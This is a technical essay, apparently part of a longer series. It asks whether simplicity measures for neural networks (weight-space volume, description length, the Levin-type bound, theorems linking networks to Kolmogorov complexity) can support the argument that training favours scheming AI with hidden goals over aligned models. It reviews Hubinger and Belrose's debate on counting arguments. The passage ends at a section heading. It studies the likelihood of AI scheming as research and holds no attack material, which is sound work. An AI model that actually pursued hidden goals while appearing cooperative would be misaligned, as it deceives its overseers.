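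Goals are also too complex for this method. When each of the 11 billion four-state machines runs once, an output that only one of them produces gets a complexity of about 33 bits, the highest the method can assign. With five states the maximum is about 45 bits. A goal that takes several hundred bits to write down would almost certainly never appear in the output, so the experiment couldn't rank it against another goal.

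## Can a network architecture serve as the reference machine?

Researchers searched for a natural machine that would suit every purpose, but people who compare goals only want to predict what training does to a neural network. A network's architecture already works much like a reference machine, because it turns a string of numbers, the weights, into behaviour.

### Weights as programs

On this proposal, the weights play the part of the program and the parameter-function map plays the part of the machine. Write F for the map, θ for a setting of all the weights and f for a function from inputs to outputs, so that F(θ) = f means that the setting θ computes f. A universal machine gives each string x two numbers, the length of its shortest program and minus the logarithm of its weight in the universal prior. An architecture A likewise gives each function f two numbers:

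L_A(f) = the smallest |θ| such that F(θ) = f

V_A(f) = -log2 P(F(θ) = f).

Here |θ| is the length in bits of a description of the weights in some agreed code. P, the function's weight-space volume, is the probability that weights drawn at random from a stated distribution compute f. The obvious distribution is the one from which developers draw the starting weights. On a universal machine, the coding theorem keeps the two numbers within a constant of each other, but it doesn't cover architectures in general, where they can differ by more than a constant.

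### A network with nine weights

We can work out both measures by hand for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, where +1 stands for true and -1 for false. Each hidden or output unit multiplies each of its two incoming signals by a weight, adds the two products and a third weight, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and -1 if negative. If every weight is +1 or -1, the total is never zero, and the nine weights have 2^9 = 512 settings.

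A single unit of this kind computes the AND or the OR of its two signals, possibly with one or both of them reversed. XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, needs all three units. The network can compute it as "a or b, and not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Either hidden unit can compute either half of each formula, which makes four arrangements. Each hidden unit can also compute the opposite of its half if the output unit reverses that signal, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 settings. AND has 32 settings, mainly because one hidden unit can compute it while the other computes any of several functions that don't affect the result.

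So V_A is 4 bits for AND and 5 bits for XOR. AND is exactly one bit simpler, with no unknown constant, and a random setting is twice as likely to compute AND as XOR.

The numbers change if the weights can also be zero, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 settings. (A total of zero now counts as negative.)

| Function | Settings out of 512 | V_A | Settings out of 19,683 | V_A | Fewest non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
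| Always false | 80 | 2.7 bits | 7,465 | 1.4 bits | 0 |
| Copy the first input | 16 | 5 bits | 846 | 4.5 bits | 2 |
| AND | 32 | 4 bits | 841 | 4.5 bits | 3 |
| XOR | 16 | 5 bits | 54 | 8.5 bits | 6 |

Without zeros, copying the first input is as complex as XOR, because no unit can ignore a signal. Allowing zeros makes copying about as simple as AND and increases AND's advantage over XOR from one bit to four.

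The other measure, L_A, depends on how the weights are written down. If no weight can be zero, storing each as one bit makes every setting nine bits long, so every function comes out equally complex. If zeros are allowed, one could list only the non-zero weights, using four bits for the position of each, one bit for its sign and a four-bit stop code at the end. AND then takes 19 bits and XOR takes 34. Under the universal prior, a 15-bit difference would mean odds of 32,768 to 1 in favour of AND, but a random setting of this network is only about 16 times as likely to compute AND as XOR. The difference in bits would also change with the code. L_A therefore brings back the choice of language. V_A is the better candidate because it needs no code.

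### Why use the network's own measure?

Carlsmith distinguishes two notions of simplicity, which he thinks Hubinger sometimes conflates. Re-writing simplicity is the length of a network's algorithm when someone re-writes it in a programming language such as Python. Parameter simplicity is how few of its own parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity, because it avoids translation into an arbitrary language and because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. He notes that re-writing assumes the network's algorithm has a description more abstract than the network itself. Otherwise the Python program would just reproduce the network.

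Carlsmith leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity, and one way is by weight-space volume. Singling out one of the 512 settings above takes nine bits. Since 32 of them, or 2^5, compute AND, training has to get only 9 − 5 = 4 bits right. A weight that can change without affecting the function adds nothing to V_A.

The main argument for this measure is causal. Gradient descent changes a network's weights, not a Python program. Developers draw the initial weights from a known distribution, and the parameter-function map alone determines how changing the weights affects behaviour. Two researchers who disagree about whether LISP or Python is more natural would still get the same count for the same network.

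One could rig an architecture to favour a particular function, just as one can rig a universal machine. For example, half of the weight settings might trigger a special circuit that always computes that function. But this would be a different network, and whether the developers built it is a matter of fact, whereas no comparable fact rules out a rigged universal machine.

### Do arguments about Turing machines carry over?

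Hubinger and Nora Belrose disagreed about this in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post by Belrose and Quintin Pope. Belrose and Pope argue against the claim that training will probably produce a schemer because more goals lead to scheming than to honest cooperation. They point out that a similar argument would wrongly predict that networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though nearly all the functions that fit those 992 get most of the others wrong.

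Hubinger replied that one should count programs instead of functions. Suppose a universal machine reads an endless tape of random bits. A program that memorises its answers fixes many of those bits, whereas a program for a simple rule fixes only a few, so a random tape is more likely to contain the simple rule. Counting programs this way correctly predicts generalisation. Hubinger granted that it leaves open which universal machine to use, and suggested choosing one whose prior matches what machine learning does in practice as closely as possible.

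Belrose saw no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to transfer to neural networks. Belrose took Hubinger's earlier arguments about parameters more seriously, but did not accept them either. Hubinger answered that one can make the formalism more realistic in many ways, that most of these changes don't seem to affect the conclusion, and that he would welcome a concrete model that changed it. Belrose thought an obviously incorrect formalism was much worse than none, and pointed to research on networks' bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

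Hubinger's rule that the machine must match neural networks makes the networks the standard and the machine only a model of them. A rough model can be useful if it is accurate enough for the question. A rule for addition would be shorter than 100 million memorised answers in Python, LISP and almost any other ordinary language, so the fact that networks generalise doesn't help us choose among these languages. The difference in complexity between two goals could still vary by many bits from one language to another.

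Belrose's objection doesn't settle the question either, because two very different mechanisms can rank functions similarly. Elsewhere in the discussion, Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a network's actual parameters, but that nobody yet understands them well enough to do it effectively.

### When "simple" just means "probable"

If complexity is defined as V_A, then P(f) = 2^-V_A(f) by definition, so random weights favour simple functions in every architecture, including a rigged one. This is trivial simplicity again. Carlsmith's example is a murder in a town of a thousand people. "The murderer is a man" is more probable at the outset than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". We can call it simpler for that reason, but then "simpler" only means "more probable". Carlsmith understands Occam's razor as the substantive claim that things which are simple by some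 independent standard are also more probable.

Belrose and Pope raise the same objection to arguments that schemers have simple goals. They write that if "simple" means having a short description in a language where likely hypotheses have short descriptions, then simplicity is "simply another word for likelihood". Our intuitions about which goals are simple would then be no guide to which are likely.

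Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the word "simplicity" can make a substantive assumption look like an established principle. Classical learning theory justifies a preference for simple classes of functions, where a class is simple if it is not flexible enough to fit just any data. If a learner chooses a function from such a class and has enough training data, a theorem guarantees that its error on that data is probably close to its error on new data. This guarantee does not cover networks that can fit almost any data. Newer explanations of their success therefore rely on properties of the individual function that training finds, such as having a short description, and these properties are also called simplicity. No theorem connects them to good predictions.

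It is easy to make the same mistake about goals. Accumulating gold coins seems like a simple goal, and experiments suggest that random networks favour simple functions, but "simple" may not mean the same thing in both cases. Copying an input seems simpler than XOR, but the two had equal volumes in the network without zeros. Nobody has measured the volume of an aligned model's goal or a schemer's, so the intuition about gold coins is unsupported.

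### The Levin-type bound

The definition would be more informative if functions with large volumes also turned out to be simple by an independent standard. A theorem that goes back to Levin offers a result of this kind. In the form given by Mingard (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(-K(f) + O(1)),

where K(f) is Kolmogorov complexity on some universal machine U, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the network but not on f.

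Mingard's co-author Joar Skalse sketches the proof in the comments on *Why neural networks generalise*. A program can go through every setting of the weights, work out how probable each function is, and build a self-delimiting code that gives the shortest words to the most probable functions. For the 512 settings above, one such code has three-bit words for "always true" and "always false", four-bit words for AND and seven similar functions, and five-bit words for XOR and the other five. To describe f, one needs only this program and the word for f. If c is the length of the program, plus at most a bit for rounding, then

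K_U(f) ≤ -log2 P(f) + c,

and rearranging gives the bound. The proof assumes that there are finitely many settings, which is true of weights stored in a computer.

Carlsmith, who hadn't looked into the theorem in depth, thought it seemed "fairly vacuous". The same proof would work for any distribution over the parameters, because the distribution supplies a code in which its most probable functions have short descriptions. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument applies to any machine learning algorithm. Skalse replied that it is general but not vacuous. It requires many more parameter settings than functions, and a map from settings to functions that is simple compared with the functions it produces and favours some of them over others. Not every learning algorithm meets these conditions. Shah agreed that the argument wasn't vacuous but didn't find it compelling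 without the experiments. Mingard also relies partly on experiments when he calls the bound non-vacuous.

How much the bound rules out depends on c. Listing the answers of a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs takes 2^20 bits, or about a million, and most such functions have no much shorter description. If 10,000 bits are enough to describe the network and its starting distribution, the bound limits the probability of each of those functions to about 2^-1,000,000. An architecture that gave one of them a probability of 1/2 would have to contain a description of it. The bound therefore excludes architectures that are easy to describe but rigged to favor one of these functions.

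For small differences, Carlsmith's charge is essentially right. Any function of two inputs can be written out in four bits, but a program that describes the nine-weight network and builds its code would surely take more. The bound on P(f) is then greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. If two larger functions differ by five bits in K_U, either can have the larger volume without violating the bound, because c is far more than five bits. K_U also still depends on the choice of U.

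Another problem for the simplicity argument is that the bound is only an upper limit, so although a complex function can't have a large volume, a simple one can have a small volume. Skalse's example is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It has a very short program, but an ordinary fully connected network has no compact way to represent "each output equals the matching input". When trained only on odd numbers, such a network doesn't generalise reliably to even ones. In a discussion under *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, Mingard agrees the evidence shows that large volume implies simplicity and not the reverse, though he expects simple functions with small volumes to be rare.

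Under the universal prior, a string x has a probability of at least 2^-K_U(x), so a shorter program guarantees a higher minimum probability. The argument that schemers are likely because their goals are simple needs a similar guarantee, which the Levin-type bound doesn't provide.

### What a finite network gives up

A fixed network lacks this guarantee because it isn't a universal machine. You can't set some of its weights to make it simulate any machine you like, with the remaining weights as that machine's program. It also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a procedure as often as a problem requires unless someone runs it repeatedly. If we remove the hidden units from the example above, no setting of the weights computes XOR, and V_A(XOR) is infinite. The invariance theorem doesn't apply to such a machine, so a comparison made on one architecture may not hold on another, even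 for functions that differ enormously in complexity.

In return, V_A is computable in principle by counting settings. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 trillion) settings, so in practice we have to estimate V_A. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume of the region around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. The estimates shrink as training proceeds and are smaller for networks that generalise badly. The paper concludes only that its estimate at least correlates with the true local volume, which is too weak to support a claim about a five-bit difference.

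The volume also depends on the distribution of the weights. One commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks* worked out the volumes for a single unit with inputs of 0 and 1 and weights drawn uniformly between -a and a. AND gets 1/48 of the settings and OR gets 1/24, so OR is one bit simpler. If the weights instead come from a normal distribution centred on zero, OR still gets 1/24 but AND gets only about 1/68, and the difference grows to about 1.5 bits. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that the probabilities in larger networks also change with the spread of the starting weights and the number of layers. The developers have settled these choices for any particular training run, so the causal argument still picks out one distribution.

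A network architecture doesn't determine how close two functions must be to count as the same. We have to choose this tolerance because, when outputs are real numbers, hardly any two settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Suppose f requires ten weights to be accurate to within ε, and g requires eleven. Their volumes are then roughly proportional to ε^10 and ε^11. Halving ε adds ten bits to V_A(f) and eleven to V_A(g), so the difference between them grows by one bit each time, and nothing in the training process determines how small ε should be.

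Mingard avoids this by looking only at a network's final decisions on a fixed set of images. For goals, the choice of inputs is then crucial, because a schemer and a well-meaning model compute the same function on the training inputs and so have the same volume. To compare them, we have to choose which situations outside training to include.

Even then, V_A measures functions, and a goal corresponds to many functions. Agents that all seek the coin may take different routes and make different mistakes. Belrose and Pope think goals are just a way of classifying behaviour, with no separate fact about what a network is really after. On that view, a goal G is a set of functions, and its complexity is

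V_A(G) = -log2 of the sum of P(f) over every f in G.

Researchers still have to choose the boundary of G. If one counts an agent as coin-seeking when it reaches the coin in 90% of levels, and another requires 99%, they are measuring different sets. A set with half the volume is one bit more complex. People who, like Hubinger, believe that a goal can be a distinct part of a network would need a way to find that part in the weights before they could measure anything.

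The number of functions in each group also matters. *A brief note on simplicity bias* points out that complex functions can be more probable as a group even when each one is less probable than any simple function. This happens in the network without zeros. "Always true" and "always false" have 80 settings each, while AND, OR and six similar functions have 32 each, so the eight functions together have 256 settings and the two constants have 160. So even if one particular aligned goal had a larger volume than any particular schemer's goal, schemers' goals could still have the larger total volume.

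### Does training follow volume?

So far this applies only to random weights. V_A predicts the result of training only if gradient descent chooses among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to their volumes. In the experiments discussed in *Why neural networks generalise*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that the probabilities from gradient descent agreed fairly well with those from volume across many orders of magnitude. Skalse accepts that gradient descent adds some bias, but thinks it is quite small compared with the bias from the parameter-function map. That added bias could still matter a great deal when two goals differ by only a few bits, because a tenfold error in the odds amounts to 3.3 bits.

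In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to explain why later experiments had disagreed. Drawing random weights until a network fitted its training data had given worse results than gradient descent, but only with 32 training examples or fewer. In experiments using another method and much more data, typical well-fitting networks had done about as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothes. Their networks had two-valued weights like the example above, but about 76,000 to 152,000 of them.

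Nobody can count the settings of such a network, so Pakman and colleagues used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many settings produce each combination from the corrections needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally. They then compared the most common test accuracy among settings that fitted all the training data with the accuracy that gradient descent reached. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank with more data.

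This suggests that volume explains more of a network's success when there is more data, at least in small networks. But two methods can reach the same test accuracy while favouring different functions, so a result like this can't show that gradient descent matches the volumes of two particular goals to within a few bits.

Changing the measure again could remove the discrepancy. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the share of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which they note is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. The negative logarithm of that share would be a definite number of bits, and differences in it would convert directly into odds for that training procedure. But those are the odds we were supposed to predict from simplicity, and we would need to study the training runs to find them.

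A real explanation would start from a property that we can recognise before counting any weights, and show that it determines the volume. Mikulik, Louis and colleagues (2019) proved such a result for a single unit with n yes-or-no inputs and no constant weight. If the starting weights are random, the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n - 1. With seven inputs, the unit therefore outputs no for every combination with probability 1/128, a far larger share than a typical function gets. Mingard acknowledges that the theorem doesn't explain why, among functions with the same number of yes outputs, regular patterns come up more often than irregular ones. Musat connects the overall size of the weights to Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody has yet proved anything comparable about the volume of a goal.

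## Do a network's own measures agree with Kolmogorov complexity?

If an architecture's description length L_A or volume measure V_A always stayed within a few bits of Kolmogorov complexity (K), people could compare two goals by program length and expect that measure to agree. Researchers have proved several links between K and measures like these. Nearly all the links are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as functions grow more complex but don't establish how large the discrepancy is for any particular function.

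### Networks that can run any program

The invariance theorem doesn't apply to a transformer that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place such transformers inside TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

Letting the network take more steps removes the limit. One way is chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate text and reads it back before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that very few extra steps add little. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, slightly modified transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve when their steps are limited in the same way. With no limit on the steps, transformers can simulate any Turing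 machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that in the original proof, from 2021, the transformer takes one step for each step of the Turing machine and writes down the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and how its head moved. Another way is to loop the network, applying the same layers repeatedly to their own output.

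*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function if its prompt describes a suitable Turing machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a similar result and warns that training may not find such a transformer. In both cases the program is in the prompt. An argument about which goals training produces needs the program to be in the weights, because those are what training changes.

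Like Bédard's unary machine, a transformer could run every program and still have unbounded overhead. We therefore need to know how many weights it takes to store a program of n bits.

### The smallest network for a function

Musat answers this question for looped transformers. These networks apply one block of layers repeatedly to a context that grows by one position per step, so they never run out of memory. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies below a fixed maximum. Musat measures a network's size by its weight norm, here the sum of the absolute values of its weights, each raised to a power p (usually 2). Developers often train with weight decay, which lowers the norm somewhat by shrinking all the weights slightly after each update.

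In the simplest case, the weights can only be -1, 0 or 1, and the norm is the number of non-zero weights. Write N(f) for the fewest non-zero weights with which any network of this kind computes f. Musat's theorem is then

N(f) ÷ (K(f) / log2 K(f)) → 1 as K(f) → ∞.

With finer weights, the same holds if one measures the norm in units of δ^p, the contribution of the smallest possible non-zero weight.

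The proof first turns a network into a program. Take a network with N non-zero weights and delete every unit that has no non-zero weight coming in. At most about N units remain, so log2 N bits are enough to say which unit a given weight comes from. A few more bits per weight record which unit it leads to and what its value is. A fixed program can read this list and simulate the network, so

K(f) ≤ N log2 N + rN + a constant,

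where r is a fixed number of bits per weight that Musat does not work out.

The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program as a pattern of zeros and ones in a large square block of weights. A small circuit with a row counter and a column counter reads the block one entry per step and copies it into the context. A fixed set of other weights then acts as an interpreter, simulating a Turing machine that uses the context as its tape, decodes the pattern and runs the program.

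The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. If exactly one weight in a row of 1,024 is non-zero, its position carries ten bits of information and its sign carries one. In a larger network, each non-zero weight has more possible positions, so it carries more bits. A network can therefore store n bits in roughly n / log2 n non-zero weights. The first half of the proof shows that no network can do much better, because writing down a position never takes much more than log2 N bits.

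### The slack at a million bits

If K(f) is a million bits, then K(f) / log2 K(f) is about 50,000, so the theorem suggests a network with about 50,000 non-zero weights. By the same formula, a function 50 bits more complex needs about two more weights.

The proof can't determine N(f) nearly that precisely. The first inequality requires at least 48,600 non-zero weights if r is five, but only 39,600 if r is ten. Raising r by one bit adds about 50,000 bits to the program, a thousand times Carlsmith's 50-bit limit.

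The construction in the other direction is looser still. For a program of a million bits, Musat's formulas give a block with 2,518 rows and about 375,000 ones, and the circuit that reads it adds up to 28,000 weights. A block with 4,000 rows would reduce the total to about 160,000, not counting the interpreter. Musat chose the formulas to get the right limit, not to minimize the total at any particular size.

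Finer weights increase the slack. With δ = 1/256, one weight of size 1 adds as much to the sum of squared weights as 65,536 weights of size δ. The circuit for Musat's block has about 23,000 weights of size 1, so the bound for a million-bit program rises to about 1.5 billion units. The limit is still K / log2 K, but this construction approaches it only for extremely long programs.

The theorem also concerns the whole function a network computes, so for an AI system, K(f) includes the world model and the planning as well as the goal. If these came to a trillion bits, the smallest network would have about 25 billion non-zero weights, and one extra bit per weight would add 25 billion bits. Musat doesn't prove a conditional version that would take the world model as given and isolate the goal.

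The theorem also can't help anyone choose a reference machine, because it holds for every optimal machine, including one designed to output a chosen goal from a one-bit program. Switching between optimal machines changes K(f) by at most a constant, so the ratio of the old value to the new one still tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The theorem would still hold if every complexity grew by its own square root, which is a thousand bits for a function with a complexity of a million bits.

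### One best network and all the others

Even a perfect link between N and K would connect K only to the smallest network for each function, which resembles L_A. It would not connect K to V_A, which counts all the networks. Musat looked for a counterpart of the coding theorem that would link the smallest network to this count for looped transformers, and found reasons to doubt that one exists.

The obvious prior, which gives each function a probability proportional to β^-N(f), doesn't work because these weights add up to infinity for every β greater than 1. The number of functions that programs of up to K bits can compute grows roughly as 2^K, while the weight of each falls only as β^(-K / log2 K). With β = 2^20, the weights fall fast enough to offset this growth up to about a million bits. For longer programs, log2 K exceeds 20 and the number of functions grows faster than their weights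 fall.

Random weights don't favour short programs either, at least in the cases Musat could settle. Suppose every weight is drawn independently from the same distribution and the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. To produce any, some unit needs both a non-zero weight coming in and a non-zero weight leading to the output, and a few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network will almost never include such a pair. Musat leaves open whether networks with ever more non-zero weights could still favour short programs. This open case includes ordinary starting distributions, in which nearly every weight is non-zero.

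For training, Musat proves that with the right strength of weight decay, the function at the global optimum (the best possible setting of the weights) compresses the training data almost as well as the best choice under the universal prior. Here too, "almost" means that the ratio of the two total lengths tends to 1. If the best total is a million bits, a function that needs 1% more is 10,000 bits worse. Musat notes that the function at the optimum need not be the best choice under the universal prior, so two networks with different goals could both satisfy the theorem.

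### Volume in place of program length

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, starts from volume instead. SLT is singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in neural networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory. Singular learning theory normally assumes that all the data come independently from one distribution, so it is hard to apply to a classifier trained on animals outdoors and then tested indoors. Bushnaq wanted a bound for networks that, like the universal prior, doesn't need this assumption.

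His learner starts with equal belief in every setting of the weights within some finite region. It predicts yes-or-no labels by averaging the predictions of all the settings, and shifts its belief towards those that have predicted well. For any setting w and any tolerance ε, let C(w, ε) be minus the logarithm of the share of settings whose predictions match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. After n predictions,

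learner's total error ≤ w's total error + nε + C(w, ε),

with all errors in bits. The proof is short. A share 2^-C(w, ε) of the settings match w, and each of them gives the n labels at least 2^-nε times the probability that w gives them. The average over all settings can't be smaller than the contribution from this group, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

C(w, ε) appears in this bound where program length appears in the corresponding bound for the universal prior. It is a version of V_A with a uniform distribution over the weights and an explicit tolerance. Two goals that agree throughout training can have different values of C, because the settings must match w on every input, or at least every input the learner might encounter. The bound has no unspecified constant and holds for any amount of data.

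It also suggests how to choose the tolerance ε. A larger ε makes C smaller but nε larger, and the best ε minimizes nε + C. For two functions that require ten and eleven accurate weights, C is roughly 10 log2(1/ε) and 11 log2(1/ε). With a thousand predictions, the minimum totals are about 76 and 82 bits, a difference of six bits. With a million predictions, they are about 175 and 191 bits, a difference of 16. The tolerance is then no longer arbitrary, but how much simpler one function is than another depends on how much data the learner has seen.

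The bound limits how badly the learner can do if w is a good predictor. It doesn't determine which of two goals the learner will follow where they differ, because that depends on the actual volumes of both. Bushnaq studies an ideal Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may arrive at a different goal.

### Translating between machines and architectures

To connect C to program length, Bushnaq first considers universal machines with limited time and memory. Given enough extra time and memory, a learner that averages over programs on one such machine can match a learner on another, except for extra error equal to the length of one interpreter. He says this extra error is typically small for the machines people usually consider. That is reasonable for a learner that makes millions of predictions, but even Tromp's 130 bits is far more than a five-bit difference between two goals that agree on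 all the data.

He then makes two conjectures that would extend this to networks. The first is that a learner averaging over programs should predict about as well as any given network w, with an extra loss of C(w, ε) plus the length of a program that describes the architecture. The second is that a learner averaging over weights should predict about as well as any given program, with an extra loss of the program's length plus the number of bits needed to set up the universal machine in the weights. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like switching from one programming language to another.

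Bushnaq guesses that something like the network-to-machine conjecture is true, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network to a given precision. He thinks the machine-to-network conjecture is false for architectures in general. His definition of an architecture covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

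He originally expected the conjecture to hold for every architecture that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as a transformer with chain of thought, but he couldn't prove it. The obstacle is the storage that a short program leaves unused. On a universal machine with a 10,000-bit tape, a 1,000-bit program leaves 9,000 bits that can take any value, so 2^9,000 tapes run the same program, which is exactly 2^-1,000 of all possible tapes. In a network that stores one bit per unit, the spare units must stay inactive or they will disturb the computation. A strongly negative constant weight keeps a unit inactive and lets its other weights vary widely, though not completely freely.

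Bushnaq's attempts at a proof therefore ended with the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, the guarantee would be 1,000 bits weaker for a 1,000-bit program and a million bits weaker for a million-bit program. He leaves open whether a better construction might remove the factor or the conjecture might need some further property of the architecture.

### Choosing the code to fit

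The problem of unused weights disappears if one can choose how to count them. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, do this in order to design better training objectives. In their simplest version, the objective is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels of a dataset by first sending a model and then correcting its predictions:

total length = -log2 α(h) - log2 P(labels | inputs, h),

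where h is a setting of the weights and α is a prior over settings. Different priors give different lengths for the same network.

Shaw and colleagues prove that, under some priors, the shortest total description length for transformers comes within a constant of the shortest for programs as the limits on time and memory rise. The constant doesn't depend on the dataset. To prove this, they take any universal machine T and compile an interpreter for it into the transformer's weights. They encode the program in extra weights attached to a prompt in front of the input.

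They also construct a more flexible version, in which a program z takes |z| + c_T bits plus a constant for describing the prior, where c_T is the number of bits needed for the interpreter. Unused program weights keep their prior distribution, so they add no bits. The prior for each program weight has two narrow peaks, at -1 and 1, and choosing a peak takes exactly one bit. With a single bell curve centred on zero, the weight has to be well away from zero for its sign to be reliable, which takes much more than one bit. Shaw and colleagues find that the bell-curve prior implicit in weight decay, like a uniform prior, makes every bit of program take more than one bit to encode.

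The number of parameters also depends on where the program is stored. When they stored it in the transformer's ordinary layers instead of the prompt weights, the number of parameters in their construction grew with the square of the program's length. A thousand-bit program would then take on the order of a million parameters, whereas Musat's sparse patterns need fewer non-zero weights than the program has bits, provided the program is long enough.

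These theorems don't help choose T. A prior based on a LISP interpreter and one based on a Python interpreter both satisfy them, with different constants. Shaw and colleagues give no figure for c_T, and they note that the additive constant becomes negligible only as the dataset becomes more complex. They recommend flexible priors that don't depend too heavily on one Turing machine. That is sensible advice for compressing data, but it doesn't determine which of two goals is simpler.

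They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of up to 20 binary digits contains an odd number of ones, then tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. Weights they set by hand took 870 bits to describe and got every string right. Training from random weights with the same objective produced a network that took 2.8 million bits to describe and got all the training strings right, but only 60% of the longer ones.

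A much smaller network, trained to copy four binary digits, showed the same problem. Training reached a total length of 337 bits at best, compared with 99 for a solution set by hand. In both cases a short description existed, but an optimiser designed to minimise description length failed to find it. Standard training doesn't have this objective, so there is less reason to expect it to find the simplest network that fits. Shaw and colleagues suspect that a prior that collapsed to a single peak caused part of the problem, and a better optimiser might do better.

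### Networks without loops

A network that applies each layer only once resembles a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, so the natural measure of its complexity is the number of gates. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, connects this number to the size of the weights in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output.

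His measure R is the sum of the absolute weights, each scaled according to how strongly it can affect the output. If R is small, one can delete most of the connections without changing the output much. Keeping about R²/ε² connections holds the error below ε, and the remaining network converts into a circuit of roughly that size. To convert circuits into a network, he combines circuits of increasing accuracy. The results apply to functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error more than quadruples the size of the required circuit.

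Going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates in the worst case, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit with at most the square of the smallest possible number of gates, up to constants that Jacot leaves unspecified. If the smallest circuit had 1,000 gates, the guarantee would allow a million. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular, and he has a much tighter result for functions built from smooth pieces.

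A network's measure of simplicity also depends on smoothness. A tiny circuit can compute a function that jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, but a network with small weights can't reproduce the jump exactly. A rule like "cooperate until a certain date" could therefore be simple as a program but complex by the network's measure, if the network receives the date as a continuous quantity.

Circuit size differs from Kolmogorov complexity by much more than a constant. A program can repeat an instruction a million times with a loop, but a circuit needs separate gates for every repetition. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares learners that always choose the shortest description that fits the data. For some functions of n yes-or-no inputs, a learner using circuits needs at least about 2^n/n times as many examples as one using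 Turing machines. With 20 inputs, that is about 50,000 times as many, ignoring a constant factor. The same holds for plain neural networks that don't reuse weights.

The functions in this proof take extremely long to compute. If programs may take at most about n^c steps, for some fixed c, the advantage that Pinon and colleagues can derive from description length grows no faster than n^c (log n)². In the other direction, the same kind of guarantee shows that the Turing machine learner never needs more than a constant factor more examples than the circuit learner, because a Turing machine can simulate any circuit.

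This difference affects Hubinger's argument that a schemer's extra reasoning takes computing time but adds no description length. The argument works if a program can run its planner for longer without the program becoming longer. In a network without loops, extra steps of reasoning need extra layers with their own weights, so they may lengthen the description. A looped network, or a language model with chain of thought, can reuse the same weights for each step, which comes closer to Hubinger's assumption.

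### Which results come with usable constants?

| Result | What it connects | How closely | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musat | Smallest weight norm and K | Ratio tends to a fixed limit | Slack grows with the function |
| Shaw and colleagues | Total code length for transformers and for programs | Within an additive constant in the limit | No figure given |
| Bushnaq's error bound | Prediction error and volume | Holds for any amount of data | None unspecified, but K does not appear |
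| Bushnaq's conjectures | Learning with networks and with programs | Within additive constants, if true | Unproved |
| Jacot | Weight norm and circuit size | Up to a square | Unspecified |
| Pinon and colleagues | Learning with circuits and with programs | Ratios that depend on the number of inputs | Unspecified |

None of the proved links to K is precise enough to carry a 50-bit difference over to a network. Someone could try to get a constant by building the translation explicitly, as Tromp did for his two languages. The part of Musat's network that simulates a Turing machine uses up to 20 non-zero weights for each combination of state and symbol, plus some general machinery. A reference machine with 100 such combinations would take up to 2,000 weights, and listing their positions one by one, at about 11 bits each, would take about 22,000 bits. The weights follow a regular pattern, so a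 better encoding would shorten the list, but the 22,000-bit figure is in the range that Bauwens and colleagues estimated for interpreters between ordinary programming languages.

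## Do different architectures agree with one another?

Program length can differ by many bits from a network's own measures, so one could instead compare two goals by the weight-space volume V_A of a particular architecture. This requires choosing an architecture, and arguments about scheming usually concern future AI systems. Nobody yet knows how many layers those systems will have, what arithmetic their units will perform, or how large their starting weights will be. These details wouldn't matter if all reasonable networks ranked functions in the same order.

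Experiments with random networks provide some evidence. Researchers draw the weights at random many times, check which function each network computes, and use the frequencies to estimate P(f), the share of weight settings that compute f.

### Ten billion random networks

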